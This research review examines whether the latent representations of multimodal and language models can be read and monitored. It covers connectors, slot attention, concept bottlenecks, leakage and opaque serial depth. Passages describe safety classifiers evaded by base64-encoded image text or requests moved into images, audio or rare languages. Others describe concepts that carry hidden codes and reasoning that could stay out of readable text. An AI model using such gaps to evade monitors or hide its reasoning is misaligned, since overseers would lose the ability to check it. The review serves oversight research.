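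The other method was to train a second network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. The average error on one set of photographs was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. This gap may overstate the loss from compression, because the researchers used a simple three-layer network to rebuild LLaVA's vectors and 16-layer transformers for the other two models. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error on another set of images rose from 0.05 to 0.24, although the connector was the same. They had also rescaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation. If the error is an average per number, as its size suggests, 1.07 is no better than always guessing the mean. Li and colleagues accept that they cannot separate what the connector lost from what their second network failed to learn. The errors are therefore best treated as upper limits on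 the loss.

Comparisons within one model are more informative. On a measure of agreement with human captions, Idefics2's captions scored 66.1 for the quarter of images that were easiest to rebuild and 40.8 for the hardest quarter. LLaVA's scored 87.0 and 74.0, while Qwen2.5-VL's showed little difference. These gaps may arise because crowded images are harder both to rebuild and to describe. But when LLaVA answered questions about photographs taken by blind people, errors in rebuilding the patches that contained the answer were associated with wrong answers, and errors elsewhere were not. A general difference in difficulty would not produce that pattern, so some of the measured loss probably affects what the model can answer.

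### Whether people can read the surviving vectors

Image vectors are often considered unreadable, partly because of the tools used to read them. The logit lens, for example, works best on states near the end of the model. Krojer and colleagues instead compared image vectors with words in context. They ran about three million image captions through a language model, stored its hidden states for the words, and looked up which stored states were closest to each image vector. A patch showing part of a clock tower was close to "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

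They tested the method on 15 vision-language models. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five closest words fitted the image patch, and it agreed substantially with people on a sample of 1,020 cases. Averaged over models and layers, the method made 68% of image vectors readable, against 24% for the logit lens and 32% for comparison with the model's input vocabulary.

The result holds for different kinds of models. In nine of the 15, the researchers trained only the connector and left the language model unchanged, so the connector must have learned to produce vectors close to ones the language model already used for text. The result held even with an image encoder trained without any text. Some of the larger existing models scored much lower, at 33–35%, but in a November 2026 update the researchers traced the drops to a few stored vectors that were close to nearly everything. After they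 corrected for this, the three models with the largest drops scored roughly 50–80% across all layers.

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) gives another example of a tool failing to show readable content. The logit lens decoded image vectors in late layers as commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component that the vectors shared with text in general, the lens produced words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" for the patches showing those objects.

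The 68% reflects a loose standard, because GPT-5 counted a word as fitting if it named something visible in the patch, something conceptually related to it, or something elsewhere in the image. Knowing that a vector has to do with towers is also much less than knowing everything it encodes. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the readings affect what the model does. Their nine controlled models all convert patches one for one, without a resampler, so good readings there don't show that people could read 64 vectors that each blend information from all over an image.

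### What an overseer can wrongly assume

If the connector discards a detail and the model has no other way to get it, that detail cannot affect the model's behaviour. An agent that can crop the image or open the file again has another way. When the model has no other way, an overseer who monitors the connector's output can rule out some explanations of its behaviour. For instance, if the vectors contain no information about a face, the model did not act on who was in the picture.

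An overseer usually looks at the original image, though, and may assume that the model received everything in it. Li and colleagues describe a case in which someone asked LLaVA for the fifth number in a photograph, and it answered 18 instead of 8. A person can see the 8 clearly in the photograph, so the answer looks careless, but the patches that showed the 8 were among the ten with the highest reconstruction error in the image.

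The mistake could be more serious with an agent. An agent that works from screenshots might delete a folder despite a warning not to in small print on the screen. A reviewer who reads the screenshot may conclude that the agent ignored the warning, when the connector had blurred it beyond recovery. The remedy would be retraining the agent in the first case and sending it sharper images in the second. The reviewer could also make the opposite mistake and excuse an agent that had received the warning clearly.

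Saving the connector's output along with the screenshot would help settle such cases. Krojer and colleagues found that their method often recovered the exact words shown in an image, as a reviewer would need to do. Finding the warning in the saved output would be good evidence that it got through, but failing to find it would be weaker evidence that it was lost, because the language model may be able to use information that the method misses.

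### One monitor for text, images and audio

If different kinds of input end up as similar vectors, a single monitor might cover them all. This would close a known gap, since people can get past safety measures trained on English text by putting the same request into a picture, a recording or a rare language. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built classifiers that detect harmful requests from a model's own hidden states. To choose the layer, they computed a score from matching pairs, such as a sentence and its translation or an image and its caption:

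$$U=\text{average similarity of matching pairs}-\text{average similarity of mismatched pairs}$$

If matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.3, the layer scores 0.5. A high score means the layer represents meaning in much the same way whatever its form. The researchers took the layer with the highest score, averaged its hidden states over the whole prompt, and trained a small network to label the result harmful or harmless.

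On four tests of toxic text, the classifier was right 73.4% of the time with the chosen layer and 59.1% with the last layer. Its accuracy was 81.9% on languages that were not in its training data. PolyGuard, a separate model built to detect harmful text, reached 75.1% after the researchers trained it further on the same set of languages. The classifier's accuracy was 88.3% for images and 93.1% for audio. Because it reuses states that the main model computes anyway, it was about 120 times faster than the fastest alternative.

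Verma and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of input, using the states of three different models: Llama 3.3 70B for text, Molmo-7B for images and LLaMA-Omni 8B for speech. They did not test one monitor on all three. Only the language tests required a classifier to apply what it had learned to a new form of input. A direct test would train a classifier on text alone, then apply it unchanged to the same requests given to the same model as images and recordings.

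The image results have further limits. The harmful training examples came from two collections and the harmless ones from a third, so the classifier could have learned to tell the collections apart. As the researchers describe them, the tests contain only harmful requests, so the 88.3% is a detection rate and doesn't measure how often the classifier would flag harmless images. The classifier caught only 0.4% when the researchers encoded the text in the image in base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. All the classifiers judge what a user sends, so their success is weak evidence about whether they could detect deception by the model itself.

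*OmniGuard* (2025), a separate project with almost the same name, does use one monitor for text, images, video and audio. The monitor is a dedicated guard model trained to reason about safety before it gives a verdict, and its 7-billion-parameter version consistently outperformed strong alternatives. This shows that one monitor can cover many kinds of input, but *OmniGuard* does so by training the monitor on each kind, not by reading a shared latent inside another model.

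In both projects, the sharing comes from training, not from a bottleneck. Verma and colleagues measured similarity to find their best layers, which were in the middle and later parts of ordinary models. Artificial ciphers scored much lower than natural languages in the same layers of the same model, presumably because the model had learned little about the ciphers. LLaVA's image vectors can resemble words even though its connector does not compress them.

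A bottleneck makes different inputs pass through the same set of latents, but each input can still occupy its own part of that set. When Jaegle and colleagues trained Perceiver IO to rebuild video, sound and a label together, they hid the label from the network half the time because they feared it would otherwise store the label in a separate latent. They had used a similar method to train the original Perceiver on combined video and sound, blanking out the video in 30% of training examples. This raised the score for recognising sounds and events from 39.7% to 43.5% when the model used raw audio. If a monitor's designers want harmful speech and harmful text to have similar representations in a shared array, they will probably have to train for that too.

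## Slots and named concepts

A network usually learns how to arrange information among its latents during training, and people have to work out the arrangement afterwards. Two kinds of design are meant to give each latent a meaning in advance. In slot attention, latents compete for parts of the input, so each may end up representing one object. In a concept bottleneck model, developers tie each latent to a human-chosen label, such as "bone spur".

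### How slot attention works

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, start from the output of an image encoder, which gives one vector for each position in the image. A few slots, each a vector of 64 numbers, then collect information from these inputs:

1. The network draws each slot's starting value at random from a single bell-shaped distribution, whose mean and spread it learned in training.
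2. It computes a score M for every pair of input and slot by comparing keys with queries, as in ordinary attention. Softmax then turns the scores of each input *i* into shares that add up to 1 across the K slots:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{il}}}$$

3. Each slot *j* receives a weighted mean of the inputs' value vectors, with its shares as the weights:

$$u_j=\frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}}$$

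4. A small recurrent network combines this mean with the slot's old value to produce a new one.
5. The network repeats steps 2 to 4, three times in all during training.

Suppose input A scores 2 with slot 1 and 0 with slot 2. Slot 1 gets about 0.88 of A and slot 2 gets 0.12. Input B scores 0 with both slots, so each gets 0.5 of B. In step 3, slot 2 therefore receives a mean that is 81% B and 19% A, even though it had the same score for both inputs, because most of A went to slot 1.

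Perceiver instead applies softmax over the inputs, separately for each latent. With the same scores, the second latent would receive half of A and half of B, whatever the first one received. Nothing then makes the latents divide the scene, so all of them could attend to a dog and none to the rest of the photograph.

Competition doesn't separate the inputs completely. Softmax never gives a share of exactly zero, so a slot that mainly holds a red cube also receives a little of everything else. Because the starting values are random, the third slot may hold the cube on one run and a sphere on the next, so an overseer has to identify the slots again each time.

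### How well slots match objects

Locatello and colleagues trained the network to rebuild an image from its slots alone, without labels. They scored the result by the adjusted Rand index, which compares two divisions of an image and gives 0% for a random division and 100% for a perfect one. On three sets of computer-generated scenes, the index was 98.8% (CLEVR6, with up to six solid objects), 91.3% (Multi-dSprites, with flat coloured shapes) and 99.5% (Tetrominoes, with three blocks). The Tetrominoes figure leaves out one of five training runs, in which the network divided the images into stripes. When the flat shapes were all white on a black background, the index was only 69.4%.

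These scores cover only the objects. The network usually spread the background over all the slots, so even on simple scenes a slot rarely held only one thing.

A slot can also pick out the right object but hold only rough information about it. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the network to list the properties of every object in scenes of up to ten objects. Its average precision was 94.3% when only shape, material, colour and size had to be correct. Precision fell to 56.0% when the predicted position also had to be within 0.5 units of the true position, on axes running from −3 to 3, and to 10.8% when it had to be within 0.25 units.

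The number of slots mattered little on these scenes, as long as there were enough. A network trained with seven slots still divided scenes well when tested with 11 slots and more objects. Training with more slots than necessary made the division slightly worse.

Real photographs are harder for slot methods, and Locatello and colleagues expected theirs to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. Many later methods, starting with DINOSAUR (2023), rebuild the features of a pretrained image encoder instead of the pixels. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) used COCO, a set of everyday photographs, to test four slot methods built on the pretrained encoder DINOv2. Average overlap was between 24.5% and 34.5%, where overlap is the area that a slot's region shares with the true object divided by the total area the two cover. Overlap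 is a stricter measure than the Rand index, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Rand index figures, but 34.5% is far from one slot per object.

### Slots in multimodal models

Singh and colleagues also gave language models slots in place of image vectors. On GQA, a test of questions about photographs, Qwen2-7B answered 54–58% correctly with seven slots, 62% with the usual 196 vectors from DINOv2, and 40% with random noise. Seven slots therefore kept much of the information the questions required. FT-DINOSAUR found objects best but was the least useful of the four COCO methods for answering general questions with a smaller language model. A good division of the scene is thus weak evidence that the slots hold the right information.

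The researchers then checked whether the slots that influenced an answer covered the relevant objects. They estimated each slot's influence from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in the slot would change the output. Their best method answered 71.4% of questions correctly on a version of GQA with object outlines. Its published scores imply that, on those questions, the slots' regions overlapped the relevant objects by about 58% on average. For the most influential slots, the figure was about 22%. Some of the gap may arise because the method split one object among several slots, and gradients are only a rough guide to influence. Still, someone who inspected the slot covering a knife could easily miss what produced the model's answer about the knife.

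A more negative study, *Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, November 2026), compared four slot methods with ordinary image vectors in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The ordinary vectors did better in nearly every comparison, and the gap was largest when the model had to locate an object from a description. On one such test with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary vectors from DINOv2 scored 69.5 and the best slots scored 41.4.

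Using more slots did not close the gap. The table gives results for one slot method, FT-DINO, with the language model Vicuna-7B. MME is a general test of perception, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

| Image representation | MME score | POPE accuracy | Objects a linear probe names correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 slots | 1,436 | 82.3% | 49.1% |
| 64 slots | 1,433 | 83.7% | 66.4% |
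| 144 slots | 1,453 | 83.2% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary DINOv2 vectors | 1,661 | 86.8% | — |

Extra slots made it much easier to identify individual objects with a probe but barely improved the language model's answers. So a bottleneck can become easier for a researcher to read without becoming more useful to the model.

Dev and colleagues attribute much of the gap to information lost while the network encodes the slots. To test this, they kept each slot's region but replaced the slot's contents with the average of DINOv2's vectors in that region. The probe's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 61.2% for FT-DINO with seven slots but stayed at 62.8% for a version of DINOSAUR. FT-DINO's slots have 256 numbers and the DINOSAUR slots have 768, so the loss may come from the details of FT-DINO's design rather than from competition between slots.

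Ordinary vectors also contain information about which parts of an image belong together. Dev and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether two patches show the same object. On small objects it was right 79% of the time, compared with 62–75% for the slot methods. On large objects FT-DINO did better than the classifier, 75% to 71%. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled outlines, which the slot methods did not receive, but an overseer who has such labels may not need slots.

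Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* and argue that other tools have largely achieved the field's original goal. A segmentation model separates the objects in the image itself, and an encoder then processes each one on its own. They report that this significantly outperforms slots. The method also helps with oversight, because a vector computed from one cut-out object cannot contain anything from the rest of the scene.

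### Concepts that people choose

Slots separate parts of a scene but don't name them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network to predict named concepts from the input and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. If *g* predicts the concepts and *f* predicts the answer, the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Developers can train the two parts separately, or together by minimising

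$$L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept }j}$$

where each L measures prediction error and λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the answer.

One task used 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, labelled with ten signs of arthritis and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The other used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The jointly trained model's typical error on the X-rays was 0.418 grades, slightly less than an ordinary network's 0.441. It misidentified the species in 19.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

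The concepts were also easier to read than in a network trained only to give the answer. Linear probes fitted to the ordinary bird network got 9.3% of attributes wrong, while the concept models got about 3% wrong.

A person can also correct a concept and let the model recompute its answer. Supplying the true values of two X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Such a correction is a causal intervention in terms a radiologist understands, which neither a probe nor a slot directly allows. But when Koh and colleagues gave the X-ray concepts too little weight in training, supplying the true values made the answers slightly worse.

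### When a concept carries more than its name

That failure is a symptom of leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its name does not suggest. Imagine a model that grades knees as mild or severe and has one concept, "bone spur". Suppose spurs are equally common in both grades, so knowing whether a patient has one says nothing about severity. The model could still produce these scores:

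| | Mild | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bone spur | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bone spur | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the concept is right every time. But the exact score also reveals the grade. The true label holds 0 bits of information about severity, and the score holds 1 bit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and defines it as

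$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y)$$

where *C* is the true concept, Ĉ the model's version of it and *Y* the answer.

Suppose the model misses a spur in a mild case and gives the spur concept a score of 0.1. A doctor corrects the concept to "yes", and the software replaces the 0.1 with 0.9, a typical high score. The grade changes to severe, although the doctor only added a fact that has no bearing on severity.

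Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that recognised men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured leakage by withholding some properties from the list of concepts and testing how much the latents revealed about those properties beyond what the true concepts revealed, as a share of the total uncertainty. Their remedy adds a penalty when a latent's value differs from what its concept label alone predicts. The table compares ordinary concept models with the strictest version of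 the remedy.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

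In the first two rows, the chosen concepts contain little information about the answer, so the ordinary models' near-perfect accuracy must have come mostly from information that the concepts' names did not cover. On photographs, the remedy lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 it removed very little leakage.

A low leakage score can be misleading. With a weaker penalty, measured leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%. The concepts alone support about 30%, so the latents must still have carried the answer. The test missed this because it measured leakage of wall and floor colours, while the answer was the object's shape. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also found that an energy-based concept model had a leakage score of almost zero because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based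 Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general measure, but it was validated mainly on synthetic data.

Developers can also train the two parts of the model separately or reduce each concept to yes or no, two remedies that *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, separate training raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. Yes-or-no concepts would remove the leak in the knee example, because 0.8 and 0.9 would both become "yes". They protect less well when there are many concepts. A set of 112 yes-or-no values can carry 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8, so joint training could still turn some of the values into a private code.

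Adding a direct path from input to answer can recover accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues warn that this path may also carry information about the listed concepts, so when people change one concept, its original value may still affect the answer.

### Named concepts in a language model

The closest test of these ideas in language is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained with concepts from the start. Their software labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. A module just before the output layer splits each hidden state *h* into three parts:

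$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, û is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. If a token scores 10, for example, 4 points might come from known concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder.

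This is useful, but the known concepts are not a bottleneck. The remainder is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three add up to the original hidden state when the model runs. Madsen and colleagues discourage use of the remainder by randomly dropping it in training. They also report what share of a prediction comes from concepts, but they count named and unnamed concepts together, so a high share could come mostly from unnamed ones.

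To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the model's predicted concepts with the true labels. A penalty also discourages overlap between the known and unnamed parts, though it detects only linear relationships. The loss in performance appears modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, but those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

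The module's place in the network is a bigger limitation for oversight, because attention in the earlier layers moves information between positions in the text without going through the module. The concepts can therefore explain why the last step favoured a token, but not the computation that activated those concepts. A plan could develop in the earlier layers and appear in the module only as ordinary topics, one token at a time.

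Developers can also strengthen or suppress a concept in Steerling-8B. To suppress one, they push the hidden states away from it and directly lower the scores of related tokens. Because the scores are lowered directly, the absence of those words afterwards is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the idea. A readable feature may also have little influence on the output. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorted about 65,000 features from large vision-language models and found that 18.8% were both readable and effective at changing the output. Another 19.9% were just as readable but had little effect.

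The warnings from vision apply to language agents better than the successes do. Leakage arises because training rewards correct answers and a concept's score has room for extra information, even if nothing intends to hide that information. Both conditions would hold for an agent trained to complete tasks. The successes depend on labels that are much easier to get for images. People can outline a cube or agree that a bird has a red wing, but would find it far harder to label when an agent intends to mislead its user. Steerling-8B's concepts come from web pages, code, mathematics and academic prose, so they probably describe what a text is about better than what a model is trying to do.

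## Opaque serial depth: how much reasoning can happen between readable points

An agent's intentions are hard to label, but an overseer can at least ask how much a language model can compute before it has to produce something people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable point.

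### Counting steps in a circuit

To measure opaque serial depth, the researchers write the model as a circuit, a graph of simple operations called gates. A gate may combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number, such as replacing a negative value with zero. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path rather than the total.

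Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps. Four gates add the numbers in pairs, two gates add the four results, and a last gate adds the remaining two. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
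- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The depth is therefore 9.

Next, the researchers mark the nodes that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt and every token that the model writes. For each readable node *u*, they consider the function *f_u* that computes it from other readable nodes, and they ask how deep a circuit this function needs. The opaque serial depth is the largest answer:

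$$\text{opaque serial depth}=\max_{u}\;\min_{C\text{ computes }f_u}\text{depth}(C)$$

Taking the minimum over circuits makes the measure independent of how programmers wrote the model. Only circuits of reasonable size count, because otherwise an astronomically large table of inputs and outputs could make a deep computation look shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so each published figure is an upper bound, the depth of some circuit that computes the same function as the network. A low figure is more informative than a high one because it rules out longer hidden chains of reasoning. A high figure leaves long chains possible but doesn't show that they occur.

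In an ordinary transformer, every written token ends the opaque path. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens therefore has no more opaque depth than one forward pass at that length, and the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. If the model instead feeds unreadable continuous thoughts back into itself, the path runs through all of them, so the depth is multiplied by their number. A recurrent network that passes a latent from each token to the next falls in between. Its path can go through the layers once and along the text once, so its depth grows with the sum of layers and tokens, not the product. A lasting memory made of latents removes any architectural limit on depth.

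### Why total computation is no substitute

Companies usually describe a model's size by its parameters or its total computation, but neither figure shows how long a chain of dependent steps the model can carry out. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between total work and dependent steps. Ten people could share the work on an easy puzzle because many blanks can be filled in independently, while in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people only speed up the easy ones.

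Complexity theorists call a problem parallel if circuits of manageable size can solve it in a number of steps that grows much more slowly than the input. They widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are not parallel. Liu and colleagues call these inherently serial. One of their examples is Rule 110, which uses eight fixed rules to turn one row of on-or-off cells into the next. If this belief is right, nobody can in general compute the thousandth row without working through a long sequence of earlier ones.

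Adding filler tokens to a model's input gives it more positions to compute at, but not more serial steps. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) finds that such tokens make a transformer more powerful by widening its parallel computation, but don't let it solve problems that need more serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems solvable in a constant number of parallel steps, even with a very large amount of filler. Looping the layers more times as the input grows lets the transformer solve larger classes of problems. These results are the best reason to count loops separately from vectors.

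However, they concern the hardest cases of a problem. Liu and colleagues point out that a parallel method may solve most cases that arise in practice, or get close enough to be useful.

### Deciding what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which nodes the researchers mark as readable, and no precise technical definition determines which ones qualify. If they marked every hidden state as readable, any model would have a tiny opaque depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask what people can learn from a node and what training rewarded it for. They also suggest replacing the text at the node with a paraphrase that means the same to people and checking whether the model still performs as well. If it does worse, it may have been using something in the wording that people cannot see, although unfamiliar phrasing alone can also lower performance.

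A test like this requires a trained model. Redwood Research published its own version of the measure in September 2026, with criteria that people can apply before training starts. A set of nodes counts as readable if it meets four conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce, at those nodes, imitations of media that people understand. These include code, images and audio as well as prose.
2. The nodes output only tokens that got their meaning from that initial training, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as a marker for the end of a text.
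3. Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.
4. Training does not backpropagate through the nodes.

Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each number in a network so that later layers do better. It normally stops at a written token, because the model picks one token from a list and that choice can't be adjusted by small amounts. If it continued through the node, training could adjust the contents in many small ways that help later layers but mean nothing to a person. Redwood Research thinks the other three conditions already exclude this, but lists it separately because it is an especially likely way for readable nodes to go wrong.

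Garbled text still counts as readable, even if words such as "vantage" drift so far from their English meaning that nobody can follow them, because the tokens started out as English and the developer did nothing unusual to them.

Soft mixtures of tokens should not count as readable. A model that gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40% would normally pick one, but with a mixture it passes on 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right". The result is not a token from the original vocabulary and has no clear counterpart in written language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do count mixtures as readable, because the model's training is unchanged and the ingredients are ordinary tokens. They also cite an experiment in which only a few of the mixed lines of reasoning mattered. For a model that produces 1,000 mixtures in a row, whether they count as readable changes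 the opaque serial depth about a thousandfold. Their argument is reasonable for a model that never trained on mixtures, but it would be much weaker if a developer went on to train the model to use them.

Invented tokens also don't count as readable points. If a developer adds a thousand new symbols to the vocabulary and lets training decide what they mean, the symbols form a code that people can't read.

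The condition about kinds of data closes a loophole. Researchers can train one network to translate activations into English and another to turn the English back into activations. A developer could put this pair between the steps of a latent-reasoning model and say that everything passes through English. If the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the system would behave just like one that passed the activations directly, and the English could become an arbitrary code for them. Redwood Research counts such text as opaque.

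### A worked comparison

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of width *d* and a context of *S* tokens, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Most of the steps come from long sums. In each layer, the longest path includes three sums over *d* numbers, one over the *S* positions that attention can draw on, and one over the 128 or so numbers in an attention head, which takes 7 steps. It also includes a sum in the part of the layer that processes each position separately, usually over 4*d* numbers, which takes 2 more steps than a sum over *d*. Everything else takes about 8 steps, and 7 + 2 + 8 gives the 17.

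A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷) takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps per layer. The table compares this model with some variations.

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons in written text | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The same, but twice as wide | 60 × 90 | 5,400 |
| Runs the whole stack four times per token | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 |
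| Reasons in 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Doubling the width makes a model far larger and more expensive but adds less than 5% to its depth, so ordinary scaling has increased depth slowly. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of open models grows with about the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth would grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Running the stack four times would therefore add as much depth as about seven years of ordinary scaling.

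By the same count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The looped model in the table is slightly above that limit, and the model with 1,000 continuous thoughts is at about 300 times it.

### Different counts of the same model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a depth of at most 4,490. Redwood Research puts the same model at 1,954. Neither figure is a mistake, because the two groups count steps differently. Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so multiplying two activations by fixed weights, adding the results and applying ReLU takes one step instead of the three it takes under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition. Redwood's method also packs two 16-bit numbers into one value and runs some operations in parallel.

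The figures for two models are therefore comparable only if the same method produced both. If the methods differed, someone who saw 1,954 for one model and 4,490 for another might wrongly conclude that the second ran its layers twice. Even with a single definition of a circuit, the figure depends on how much effort goes into calculating it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator puts Gemma 3 1B at 5,728, because it misses some simplifications that a person would find. Redwood Research suggests that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of an open model's, with equal effort spent on calculating both.

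Proposed thresholds have the same problem. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 online post, quotes the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger's criterion that a model relies mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 serial operations without passing information through recognisable words. Roger counted about 400 operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, which would allow 250 passes between words. On Redwood's count, the 60-layer model above would reach the same limit after 19 passes.

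### What the number leaves out

The measure's main practical advantage is that a developer can compute it from a design and a training plan, before paying for training. The automatic calculator takes a few seconds. But the measure can mislead when people draw broad lessons from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it on a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which each token uses only some parts of a layer. They got 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that such designs probably have less depth. But their model had 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so a large part of the gap has nothing to do with experts.

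Redwood's version gains this advantage by ignoring what training does to the text, so a model that reasons in private jargon has the same depth as one that reasons in plain English. Redwood Research decided against requiring legible text because companies would then have a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest, and would be unable to know a model's depth in advance. Its researchers also suspect that garbled text will be easier to fix if depth stays low. These are fair reasons to use the measure for planning, but someone still has to check whether the finished model's reasoning makes sense.

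Even clear text may leave out the reasoning behind it. A text diffusion model writes a whole passage at once and revises it over many rounds. If one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, an overseer learns that the model changed its answer but not why. Such a model has low opaque serial depth if it passes only tokens between rounds. DiffusionGemma also passes latents, so it does not qualify under Redwood Research's criteria. Redwood expects text diffusion models' drafts to be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. It considered a rule allowing only a few tokens per pass, which would exclude these models, but left it out because it didn't expect the rule to make much difference.

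A model's opaque serial depth can also be high because of steps that do very little. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, each of the 61 layers runs an iterative rescaling procedure twice. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. A run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot contain a hidden plan. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition and says a company could easily justify an exception. Leaving the procedure out shortens the longest path by only a quarter, since other long paths remain. Kimi-K3 is a less clear case because its extra depth comes from a form of attention that updates a running state. Redwood considers this depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from added layers.

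Ordinary layers may go partly unused as well. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) changed the results of individual layers and observed the effect on later ones. Layers in the second half of the network did not build on what earlier layers had computed, and the models did not use more depth on harder inputs. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including ones trained to reason. These experiments show what existing models do by default, but a model under pressure to keep its reasoning out of the text might learn to use the spare layers.

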